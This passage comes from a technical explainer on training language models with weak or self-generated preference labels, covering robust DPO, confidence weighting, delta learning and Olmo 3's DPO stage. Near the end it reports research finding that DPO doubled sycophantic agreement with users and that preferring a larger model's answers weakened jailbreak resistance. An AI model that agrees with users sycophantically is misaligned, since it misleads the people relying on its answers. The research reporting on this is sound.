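The labeller agreed with the human annotators on only 60.6% of the pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. The larger models nevertheless did about as well with its labels as with human ones. A separate reward model, which Tao and Li call the gold reward model, scored their answers as follows:

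| Source of the labels | OPT-1.3B policy | Mistral-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning, so human labels added 2.41 points and OPT-125M's labels added 2.61. Weak labels also matched or beat human ones for OPT policies of up to 13 billion parameters, for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and for summaries of Reddit posts. Results stayed close to those with human labels even when only one sixteenth of the data, roughly 6,000 pairs, was human-labelled.

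Stronger labellers brought little or no improvement. Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B as labellers in the same way as OPT-125M, and prompted GPT-4 to label the pairs without training it. OPT-1.3B policies scored about the same with all three trained labellers, and OPT-125M's labels sometimes worked better than GPT-4's. Because OPT-125M had learned from HH-RLHF's own annotations, its occasional advantage over GPT-4 shows the value of training on examples from the task, not that small models judge better in general.

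### Whether the weak labels really match human ones

Reward models did most of the scoring of the final answers, with no human judges. Two alternative reward models gave the same overall result. GPT-4 also compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts for each of five student models. The win rates were close to 50%, but with 100 prompts the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so this comparison could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

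The apparent advantage of weak labels is also small compared with the variation between runs. Over five random splits of the data, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. The reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14 correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.37, each more than twice the difference between the averages. These results support the claim that weak and human labels performed similarly on HH-RLHF, but not the claim that weak labels were better.

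Human labels are a noisy standard. On the pairs where the labeller and the annotators disagreed, the gold reward model agreed with the labeller 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li also asked GPT-4 ten times which answer was better, for each of 100 pairs where the labeller and annotators agreed and 100 where they disagreed. Its most frequent verdict made up an average of 84% of the ten on the agreed pairs and 66% on the disputed pairs. Random choices would average 62%, so GPT-4's verdicts on the disputed pairs were only slightly more consistent than chance.

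Agreement with annotators therefore understates a labeller's accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that annotators pick the better answer 75% of the time and that their mistakes are independent of the labeller's. If the labeller is right with probability $a$, the two agree with probability $0.75a + 0.25(1-a)$. Setting this equal to the agreement rate of 0.606 gives $a \approx 0.71$. The labeller would then be wrong on 29% of the pairs, although it disagrees with the annotators on 39%.

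Which pairs are mislabelled matters as much as how many. When Tao and Li reversed 39.4% of the human labels at random, to match the labeller's disagreement rate, the OPT-1.3B policy scored 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the labeller's own labels. The gold reward model's scores explain much of this difference. On pairs where the labeller and annotators agreed, the chosen answer scored an average of 2.27 points higher than the rejected one. Where they disagreed, the labeller's choice scored only 0.36 points lower than the annotators' choice. The labeller mostly made mistakes on pairs whose answers were close in quality, while random flips also reverse pairs with a large difference in quality.

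A bias that the labeller shares with the judge is harder to rule out. In one pair, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The annotator preferred a clarifying question, and OPT-125M preferred a list that included kale and broccoli. The gold reward model scored the list 6.82 and the clarifying question 3.25. Many users would prefer the list too, but if both models favour direct answers, the policy's score will rise whether or not people like the change. Another reward model could have the same bias, so only human raters could show whether the replies have improved.

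### Two losses that allow for wrong labels

If a labeller's error rate is known, the loss can account for it. Suppose each label has the same probability $e$, below one half, of being wrong. Let $L$ be the DPO loss with the label as given and $L'$ the loss with the label swapped. For the two drafts of the note with a margin of 0.5, $L$ is 0.474 and $L'$ is 0.974 if the given label is right, and the values are reversed if it is wrong.

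Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-e)\,L + e\,L'$$

This is label smoothing, a common classification technique that treats a label as probable instead of certain. With $e = 0.2$ and a correct label, the loss is 0.8 × 0.474 + 0.2 × 0.974 ≈ 0.574.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale the result:

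$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

For a correct label, robust DPO gives a loss of (0.8 × 0.474 − 0.2 × 0.974) / 0.6 ≈ 0.307. For a wrong label, it gives (0.8 × 0.974 − 0.2 × 0.474) / 0.6 ≈ 1.141. With 80% of the labels right and 20% wrong, the average is 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141 ≈ 0.474, which is the loss DPO gives for a correct label.

This works for any margin and any $e$ below one half. When we average over random flips, the wrong label's loss appears once with weight $-e(1-e)$ and once with weight $+e(1-e)$, so it cancels. The right label's loss has weight $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$, which becomes 1 after dividing by the denominator.

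The same average can be taken of the push on the margin, counted as positive when it favours the better answer. For the pair with a margin of 0.5 and $e = 0.2$, the three losses compare as follows:

| Loss | Label right | Label wrong | Average loss | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.974 | 0.574 | 0.178 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.574 | 0.874 | 0.634 | 0.058 |
| Robust DPO | 0.307 | 1.141 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

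DPO's push would be 0.378 without wrong labels, and robust DPO restores exactly this value. Conservative DPO further weakens the push, which the wrong labels have already reduced. On many similar pairs, DPO settles at a margin of 1.39 and conservative DPO at about 0.75, so both still favour the better answer, but conservative DPO favours it less strongly.

Smoothing has an advantage when the policy memorises individual pairs. With $e = 0.2$, the conservative loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39 in favour of the given label, which limits the effect of a wrong label. Robust DPO has no such limit because its gradient weight is DPO's weight plus $e/(1-2e)$, here one third, so training keeps increasing the margin however large it is. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their loss makes larger updates in the wrong direction when a label is wrong. Correct labels on similar pairs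 have to outweigh those updates, and repeated passes over a small dataset could weaken this protection.

Robust DPO corrects for label errors on average, but it doesn't recover the information lost to them. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies and sufficiently varied training answers, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, where $e$ is the label error rate. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

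One test of robust DPO trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers then reversed each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean labels. DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82, so neither conservative DPO's label smoothing nor IPO's bounded margin improved on DPO. When the same noisy pairs were used to train a reward model for PPO, smoothing raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94. These experiments show that the correction works when its central assumption, that labels are flipped at random at a known rate, holds exactly.

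### When the error rate is unknown or uneven

The error rate has to be estimated on real data. For HH-RLHF, Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy on held-out human labels. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. They chose this error rate for robust DPO and reused it for conservative DPO, which may have put conservative DPO at a disadvantage.

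A wrong estimate brings the bias back. If the true error rate is $t$ and the loss assumes $e$, the average robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-t-e)\,L_{\text{right}} + (t-e)\,L_{\text{wrong}}}{1-2e}$$

where $L_{\text{right}}$ and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ are the DPO losses under the right and the wrong label. The second term disappears only if $e = t$. With a true rate of 20% and an assumed rate of 10%, the average loss on the pair of drafts is 0.537 instead of 0.474, and training behaves as if 12.5% of the labels were still wrong. With an assumed rate of 30%, the average is 0.349 and the second term becomes negative. Training can then lower the loss indefinitely by making the wrong answer ever less likely relative to the right one.

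Knowing a labeller's average error rate isn't enough to correct for its mistakes if the rate varies between prompts. Suppose a labeller is wrong on 5% of factual prompts and 35% of prompts about tone, with equal numbers of each. The average is 20%, but correcting for 20% overcorrects the factual prompts and leaves the tone prompts with the equivalent of 25% wrong labels.

The correction makes matters worse where the labeller is wrong more often than right. If it errs on 60% of one kind of prompt, DPO learns the wrong preference there. Robust DPO with $e = 0.2$ pushes in the same wrong direction, at first 1.67 times as hard, because it divides by $1-2e$. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models' errors do depend on the example, and that such errors are much harder to address than uniform noise. Uneven errors aren't always more damaging, though, since Tao and Li's labeller erred mostly on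 close pairs.

### Weighting pairs by the labeller's confidence

A method can estimate how reliable each label is instead of assuming one error rate for all pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) takes the per-label approach with confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO).

They replace the last layer of a small model, OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B, with an output that gives each answer a single score. They train it on 30% of the human-labelled pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which in effect makes it a small reward model. The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the pair's loss is multiplied by the confidence

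$$C = 2\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability that the label is right, so the confidence is $1-2e$, where $e$ is the estimated error rate for that pair. CW-PO multiplies by this confidence, which gives doubtful labels less weight. A label with a 90% probability of being right gets a weight of 0.8, one at 60% gets 0.2, and one at 50% gets zero. Robust DPO instead divides by this quantity to restore the strength of noisy labels.

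The reliability of the weights depends on how accurate these probabilities are. Afzali and colleagues describe the confidence score as well calibrated, but their argument shows only that it lies between 0 and 1. Their examples include pairs where the labeller disagreed with the human annotator at a confidence above 0.99.

They compared CW-PO with human labels and with Tao and Li's method on HH-RLHF, Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback. All three approaches trained the policy on the same 70% of the pairs. The score is the percentage of test prompts on which a reward model rated the trained policy's answer above that of the fine-tuned starting model, so 50% means no improvement. Averaged over the three datasets, the results were:

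| Policy and loss | Human labels | Tao and Li's method | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT-13B, robust DPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, robust DPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

The middle column supports Tao and Li's finding that unweighted weak labels perform about as well as human ones. CW-PO scored about 3.3 percentage points higher on average than training on human labels. A Qwen2.5-7B policy averaged 70.6% with CW-PO, which used 30% of the human labels, and 65.1% with DPO on all of them.

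On HH-RLHF, CW-PO's lead over human labels shrank as the Qwen2.5 policy grew, from 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 7.3 at 3 billion, 4.1 at 7 billion and 1.8 at 14 billion. Afzali and colleagues suggest that a stronger starting model leaves less room for improvement. The lead did not decline steadily with OPT models, so the results don't settle what would happen with much larger policies.

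### What produces the improvement

CW-PO adds weighting to Tao and Li's method and also uses a different labeller. The new labeller agreed with human annotators on 64.8% of pairs on average, compared with 54.9% for one trained in Tao and Li's way, and took about half as long to train. The gap between the last two columns of the table therefore can't be attributed to weighting alone.

In ablations, training the policy on only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence, rather than on all the weak labels, raised the average score from 66.7% to 70.0% for OPT-1.3B and from 60.8% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Weighting every pair did better than this filter and required no cut-off. The weights also have to fall close to zero for doubtful pairs. Using $\sigma(\Delta)$ itself as the weight, which never falls below 0.5, reduced the Qwen average from 72.7% to 69.4%.

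Replacing Qwen2.5-0.5B with Qwen2.5-7B as the labeller raised agreement with annotators only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Adding more human labels stopped helping at about 30% of the data. If annotators often disagree about close pairs, no labeller could agree with them much more often, so these plateaus don't necessarily mean that small models judge as well as large ones.

On HH-RLHF, the labeller trained in Tao and Li's way agreed with annotators on only about 52% of the pairs, barely better than chance and well below the 60.6% that Tao and Li had reported. Yet an OPT-13B policy trained on its labels scored 56.7%, almost the same as the 56.9% with human labels. The human labels may have contributed little to what the judge rewards, or the labeller and the judge may share a preference that the annotators don't have. A high score from a reward model is consistent with both explanations. GPT-4, used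 as another judge, also favoured CW-PO on average, but this study had no human raters either.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Afzali and colleagues ran each configuration once, and some of their baselines vary between experiments that appear to use the same set-up. OPT-1.3B with human labels scored 71.5% on HH-RLHF in one comparison and 64.4% in another. CW-PO scored 69.9%, which is worse than the first figure and better than the second. The reported standard deviations, mostly 1 to 5 points, come from testing one trained model on different subsets of prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs. CW-PO's advantage is more credible because it recurs across many datasets and losses, but a difference of two or three points in a single comparison is weak evidence.

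### Where a weak labeller breaks down

A labeller reproduces faults in the human labels it was trained on. Afzali and colleagues trained one on a mix of 80% harmlessness pairs and 20% helpfulness pairs, then used it to label an equal mix. CW-PO's helpfulness score was 3.1 points lower than with a labeller trained on equal shares, and the unweighted method's was 4.1 points lower. In another test, they added pairs deliberately mislabelled to favour harmful answers. As the share of these pairs rose from 5% to 20%, CW-PO's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%, and the unweighted method's fell from 70.1% to 62.2%. Weighting reduced the damage, but it can't remove errors that the labeller has learned to make confidently.

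The failure was much larger in online training, where the labeller had to compare the policy's newest answers. With Qwen2.5-3B on HH-RLHF, online DPO scored 85.3% with labels from an existing reward model, 55.1% with the weak labeller and confidence weighting, and 56.3% with the weak labeller alone. On Reddit summaries, the corresponding scores were 66.9%, 46.2% and 44.1%, so both weak-label runs did worse than the starting model.

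Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in the policy's answers. The weak labeller had learned only from the pairs in the original dataset, and the policy's new answers looked different from both the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. The labeller's size doesn't explain the failure, because the successful reward model was also built on a half-billion-parameter model. Afzali and colleagues suggest updating the labeller as the policy changes, which would require fresh labels for the new answers.

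## Pairs in which both answers are weak

A weak model can write the answers in a preference pair, in addition to judging them. No judge is needed if the larger model's answer is always treated as better than the smaller one's. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy can improve from such pairs even if it already writes answers as good as the chosen one, because it learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta.

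They hypothesise that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers does not help, because SFT trains a model to imitate given answers and these are no better than what it already writes. They expect preference training on the same pairs to take the model beyond the quality of the chosen answers.

The DPO gradient makes this plausible because it is a difference between terms for the two answers, so whatever they share, including their mistakes, largely cancels. In the train question, the larger model might have shown its working but made a division error and answered 75 km/h, while the smaller model guessed 45. A policy that learns to show its working more often may reach the correct answer, 72, even though neither model did.

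### Three bold headings preferred to two

Geng and colleagues first tested the idea on a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. They trained copies of it on answers with a fixed number of sections and counted again:

| Training | Average number of sections afterwards |
|---|---|
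| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections reduced the number of sections it wrote, as expected. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the number to 81.1, although no answer in the training data had more than three. The last two rows show that the increase is not a general side effect of DPO, since the number rose sharply only when the chosen answer had more sections than the rejected one.

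This training can also overshoot. In one printed example, the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs show that three headings are better than two but set no upper limit, and DPO keeps rewarding a wider margin when no labels contradict each other. Overshooting does no harm if the quality being trained is accuracy, but the answers in a pair usually differ in length, layout and tone too, and training can exaggerate any of these.

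A second test used general quality instead of a count. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the training data contained no answers better than those the model could already write.

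### Two small models in place of GPT-4o

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had received SFT but no preference training. The original Tülu 3 recipe collects answers from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and has GPT-4o score them, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but dropped the GPT-4o scoring. Instead, one small model wrote every chosen answer, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

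| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several stronger models | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. Training on the pairs from the small Qwen models matched training on the original data, but the lead of 0.4 points means little because the 63.4 average is the best of five random seeds. The Tülu 3 team also selected its model from several seeds. The result held for another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own original data. SimPO also worked, averaging 62.4 on the Tülu model.

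The best row tests the hypothesis less cleanly than some others. Qwen 2.5 3B was about level with the policy on average, but it scored 63.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against the policy's 31.2%. The policy's rise to 42.6% on MATH may therefore come partly from seeing better solutions. More than a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers.

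The Llama pairs are more convincing. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7% on GSM8K and the policy 76.0%, yet DPO on the pairs raised the policy's score to 81.5%. According to slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered the policy's score to 70.3%, and SFT on the 1B model's answers lowered it to 46.4%. The preference pairs therefore supplied something that neither set of answers supplied alone.

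### Model size as a label

Geng and colleagues also measured how weak a signal the model-size rule is. GPT-4o's labels matched it on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. Training the policy on the same answers with GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule.

Only the labels differed between these two runs, so the comparison isolates label quality. If GPT-4o's labels are treated as gold, the size rule recovered 109% of the gain (6.2 points against 5.7). GPT-4o is not ground truth, and the excess over 100% is within the expected variation between runs. Still, correcting up to a fifth of the labels brought no measurable benefit. GPT-4o may have introduced an error of its own, since language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers. The policy trained on its labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and AlpacaEval 2 penalises length.

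The size rule fails where larger models are worse. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted 57.6% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), while the 1.5B model resisted 71.1%. Preferring the 3B model's answers lowered the policy's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%, though its refusal of plainly unsafe requests stayed at about 96%. The original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered resistance, to 79.1%, so the shared prompts may explain much of the fall. Geng and colleagues attribute the additional fall to the pairs favouring the less resistant model. This consistent error is not visible in the overall agreement rate of 80.5%.

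When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the policy can also learn to distinguish the two models by features unrelated to quality. Qwen 2.5 0.5B's answers averaged 1,318 tokens and the 1.5B model's averaged 777, probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Some of what the policy learns from such pairs may be to avoid this repetition.

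*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines this risk with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. One of its datasets takes the chosen answers from three models and the rejected ones from three others, which makes it harder for the trained model to learn the preference from one writer's habits alone. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the reported changes are small and mixed, ranging from a loss of 2.99 points to a gain of 1.64. The large gains on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may therefore not extend to much smaller ones.

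### How large the difference has to be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which allow 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model on all of them. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each Qwen model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the difference between two models' average scores measured the size of the delta.

Larger differences produced better policies up to about 0.55 points, and then results levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Its difference and that of the Qwen 3B pairs both exceed 0.55, which helps explain why the two datasets performed alike even though GPT-4o rated the original chosen answers higher (4.44 against 3.98).

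The quality of the chosen answer still matters up to a point. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B as the chosen model improved the policy less than the difference in quality between their answers would predict, probably because that model is much weaker than the policy. Once the chosen model was about as good as the policy, using a stronger one added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from models stronger than the policy, and even SFT on answers from the 72B model helped less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. However, the policy had already been through SFT on strong data, so it had less to gain from further imitation.

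Two of the 21 pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse than before training. During these runs both answers became less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. They did not test this explanation, and pairing 32B with 14B, also two strong models, did not push the policy below its starting score. A strong model's answers are probably safer to pair with a much weaker model's than with a near equal's.

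### A theorem about two poor teachers

Geng and colleagues also prove that a difference between two poor teachers can improve a better student, in a setting simple enough to analyse. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label is 1 or 0 depending on which side of a plane it lies. An ideal vector $\theta^*$ fixes the plane. Every model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the ideal one:

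$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\alpha)}{\pi}, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta,\theta^*)$$

A model that guesses at random has $\alpha = 0$ and a perfect one has $\alpha = 1$. Let the student have alignment $\alpha_0$, the better teacher $\alpha_c$ and the worse one $\alpha_r$. The better teacher's label $y_c$ is always the chosen one, even on inputs where it is wrong and the worse teacher's label $y_r$ is right. The loss is

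$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Each training step moves the student by an amount proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, which is zero when the teachers agree. Averaged over all inputs, the steps point along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

so training moves the student in a straight line from its starting point. Each teacher's vector has a part along $\theta^*$, which is correct, and a part perpendicular to it, which is error. Subtracting one teacher from the other leaves a correct part of size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however poor both are. The subtraction also leaves some error, and the student improves at first only if

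$$\kappa = \underbrace{(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful}} - \underbrace{\alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle}_{\text{spurious}} > 0$$

Here $e_0$ is the error part of the student's vector after the whole vector is scaled to length 1, and $e_v$ is the error part of $v$. The useful term grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The spurious term measures how closely the errors left in $v$ align with the student's own errors. If they align, training reinforces those errors.

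If a student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, their alignments are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the useful term is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the spurious term averages zero and its typical size is about $0.59/\sqrt{d-1}$. With 10 dimensions that is 0.20, twice the useful term, so training would often fail. It falls to 0.013 with 2,000 dimensions, because random directions in high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's. The proof shows that above 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve this student.

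Training has to stop in time because the student keeps moving along $v$, which is itself a poor classifier. In the example, if all the errors are perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. It falls back to 80% after the student has moved roughly twice as far, and with unlimited training it would approach 57%, which is lower than either teacher's accuracy. The theorem therefore guarantees some improvement, but not a large one.

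If both teachers erred in exactly the same direction, most of the error would cancel in the subtraction, and the same student could reach about 87%. This may be a reason to pair models from one family, which probably share many mistakes, although the experiments do not isolate that effect.

### What does not carry over to language models

The weakest assumption is that the errors are random. Language models learn from similar text and make similar mistakes, so a teacher's errors may well correlate with the student's. If the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does, the spurious term is positive, and adding dimensions doesn't remove it.

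The theorem also allows only two labels for each input, so probability cannot move to a third answer. The theorem therefore rules out likelihood displacement and does not explain why the 72B pairs are harmful. It also predicts that a larger gap keeps helping, but the measured gains level off.

The right time to stop training depends on the ideal vector, which nobody knows, so researchers choose when to stop by testing. Geng and colleagues tried several dataset sizes and usually did slightly better with a subset of their 264,806 pairs than with all of them. Training on weak pairs therefore still requires some trustworthy measurements to decide how far to train, even though the pairs need no gold labels.

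### How Olmo 3 uses such pairs

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the people who proposed the hypothesis work, used the idea to train its open Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The team filtered only the chosen answers, since a bad rejected answer may sharpen the contrast. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a commentary from inside the project, credits the "very consistent delta" between the two models and notes that Hugging Face used a very similar method for SmolLM 3.

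The chosen answers in these pairs, written by Qwen3 32B, were weak only in the sense that imitating them no longer helped the model being trained. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks, well above the 70.3 of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo checkpoint used in the test. Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers, averaged 35.1. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the checkpoint's average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the checkpoint had already learned from better reasoning than the chosen answers contained.

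The scores after each stage show where the pairs helped:

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL, 750 steps | 32B: RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
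| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO accounts for nearly all of the improvement in programming and much of the improvement in competition maths. It lowered the scores for following checkable instructions, but reinforcement learning then raised them above their level before DPO. This last stage is mostly RLVR, with verifiers for maths, code and instructions, and it also uses a language-model judge for chat.

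### A substitute for a verifier or a preparation for one

Ettinger and colleagues ran the stages in different combinations on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning where it applied. The averages over ten benchmarks were:

| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when reinforcement learning followed, so most of its benefit remained after the next stage. Each combination's average score comes from one evaluation run. The report's figures for variation between repeated evaluations imply an error of about 0.2 points in each average, but this doesn't include differences between training runs.

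DPO alone scored higher than reinforcement learning alone, but this doesn't mean the pairs can replace a verifier. A thousand steps of reinforcement learning is a short run, and the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving when the team stopped at 2,300 steps for lack of computing power. The two stages also used different prompts, and only the DPO stage used answers from Qwen3 32B. On IFEval, where a program can check every requirement, only reinforcement learning improved the score, and the gains were large.

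The evidence that DPO prepares a model for reinforcement learning is better, though it varies by task. On OMEGA, a maths benchmark that the verifier's training data targeted directly, the model reached about the same score with or without DPO. On AIME 2025, the model without DPO nearly caught up. DPO's advantage lasted on AlpacaEval 2, where reinforcement learning did little to improve scores.

DPO may help partly because it made correct solutions easier to find by sampling. On the AIME problems, the chance that at least one of up to 32 samples was correct rose after DPO. This helps the next stage, since RLVR learns nothing from a prompt on which every sample is wrong. DPO also takes less computing time than reinforcement learning, which is another reason to run it first. Preference training on 100,000 pairs took Geng and colleagues four to six hours on one machine with H100 processors, while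 the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's reinforcement learning took about 15 days, later cut to six, on several machines. Olmo's own DPO stage needs more compute than Geng and colleagues' training because its reasoning is long, but its answers still need to be generated only once.

The pairs do not automatically work for other models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on the same Olmo 3 pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Accuracy fell below that of the SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe caused no such drop in a dense model. The developers then switched off the mechanisms for spreading tokens evenly across the parts, because these had been configured for higher learning rates. DPO then improved response quality and preserved reasoning ability. Both runs used the same labels, so the training procedure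 caused the drop.

Faults that a model learns from preference pairs may remain after verifier-based training. *Olmo 3* includes a separate Instruct model that answers without long reasoning, and its preference data combine 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models with 125,000 that a GPT judge labelled and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models sycophantically agree with a user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. A verifier that checks sums and test suites does not penalise sycophancy. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

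## Preference labels from the model's own agreement

A policy can also label its own answers. If it attempts a problem several times, the final answer it reaches most often is more likely to be right than one it reaches only once, because unrelated mistakes seldom lead to the same answer. Self-consistency, an established test-time technique, therefore returns the majority answer. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO; Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this majority vote during training to decide which answer in a preference pair is the chosen one.

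### One round of ScPO

The policy samples $k$ solutions to each training problem, and a script extracts the final answer from each. The vote count $V$ of a solution is the number of samples that reach the same final answer. ScPO takes a solution with the most votes as the chosen one and a solution with the fewest as the rejected one, picking at random among solutions that share a final answer. It drops the problem if the leading answer has fewer votes than a threshold $\tau$. Each remaining pair gets a weight equal to its vote margin:

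$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}} = w\,\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is DPO with the likelihood term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The reference model is the policy at the start of the round.

Suppose the policy answers the train question eight times and gets 72 km/h five times, 86.4 twice and 75 once. ScPO then pairs a solution ending in 72 with the one ending in 75 and gives the pair a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. It doesn't use the two solutions ending in 86.4. In the first round the threshold was half the votes, so five out of eight is enough. On GSM8K the threshold rose to 70% in the second round, which would exclude this problem. If all eight samples agree, there is no rejected answer, and if all eight differ, the weight is zero.

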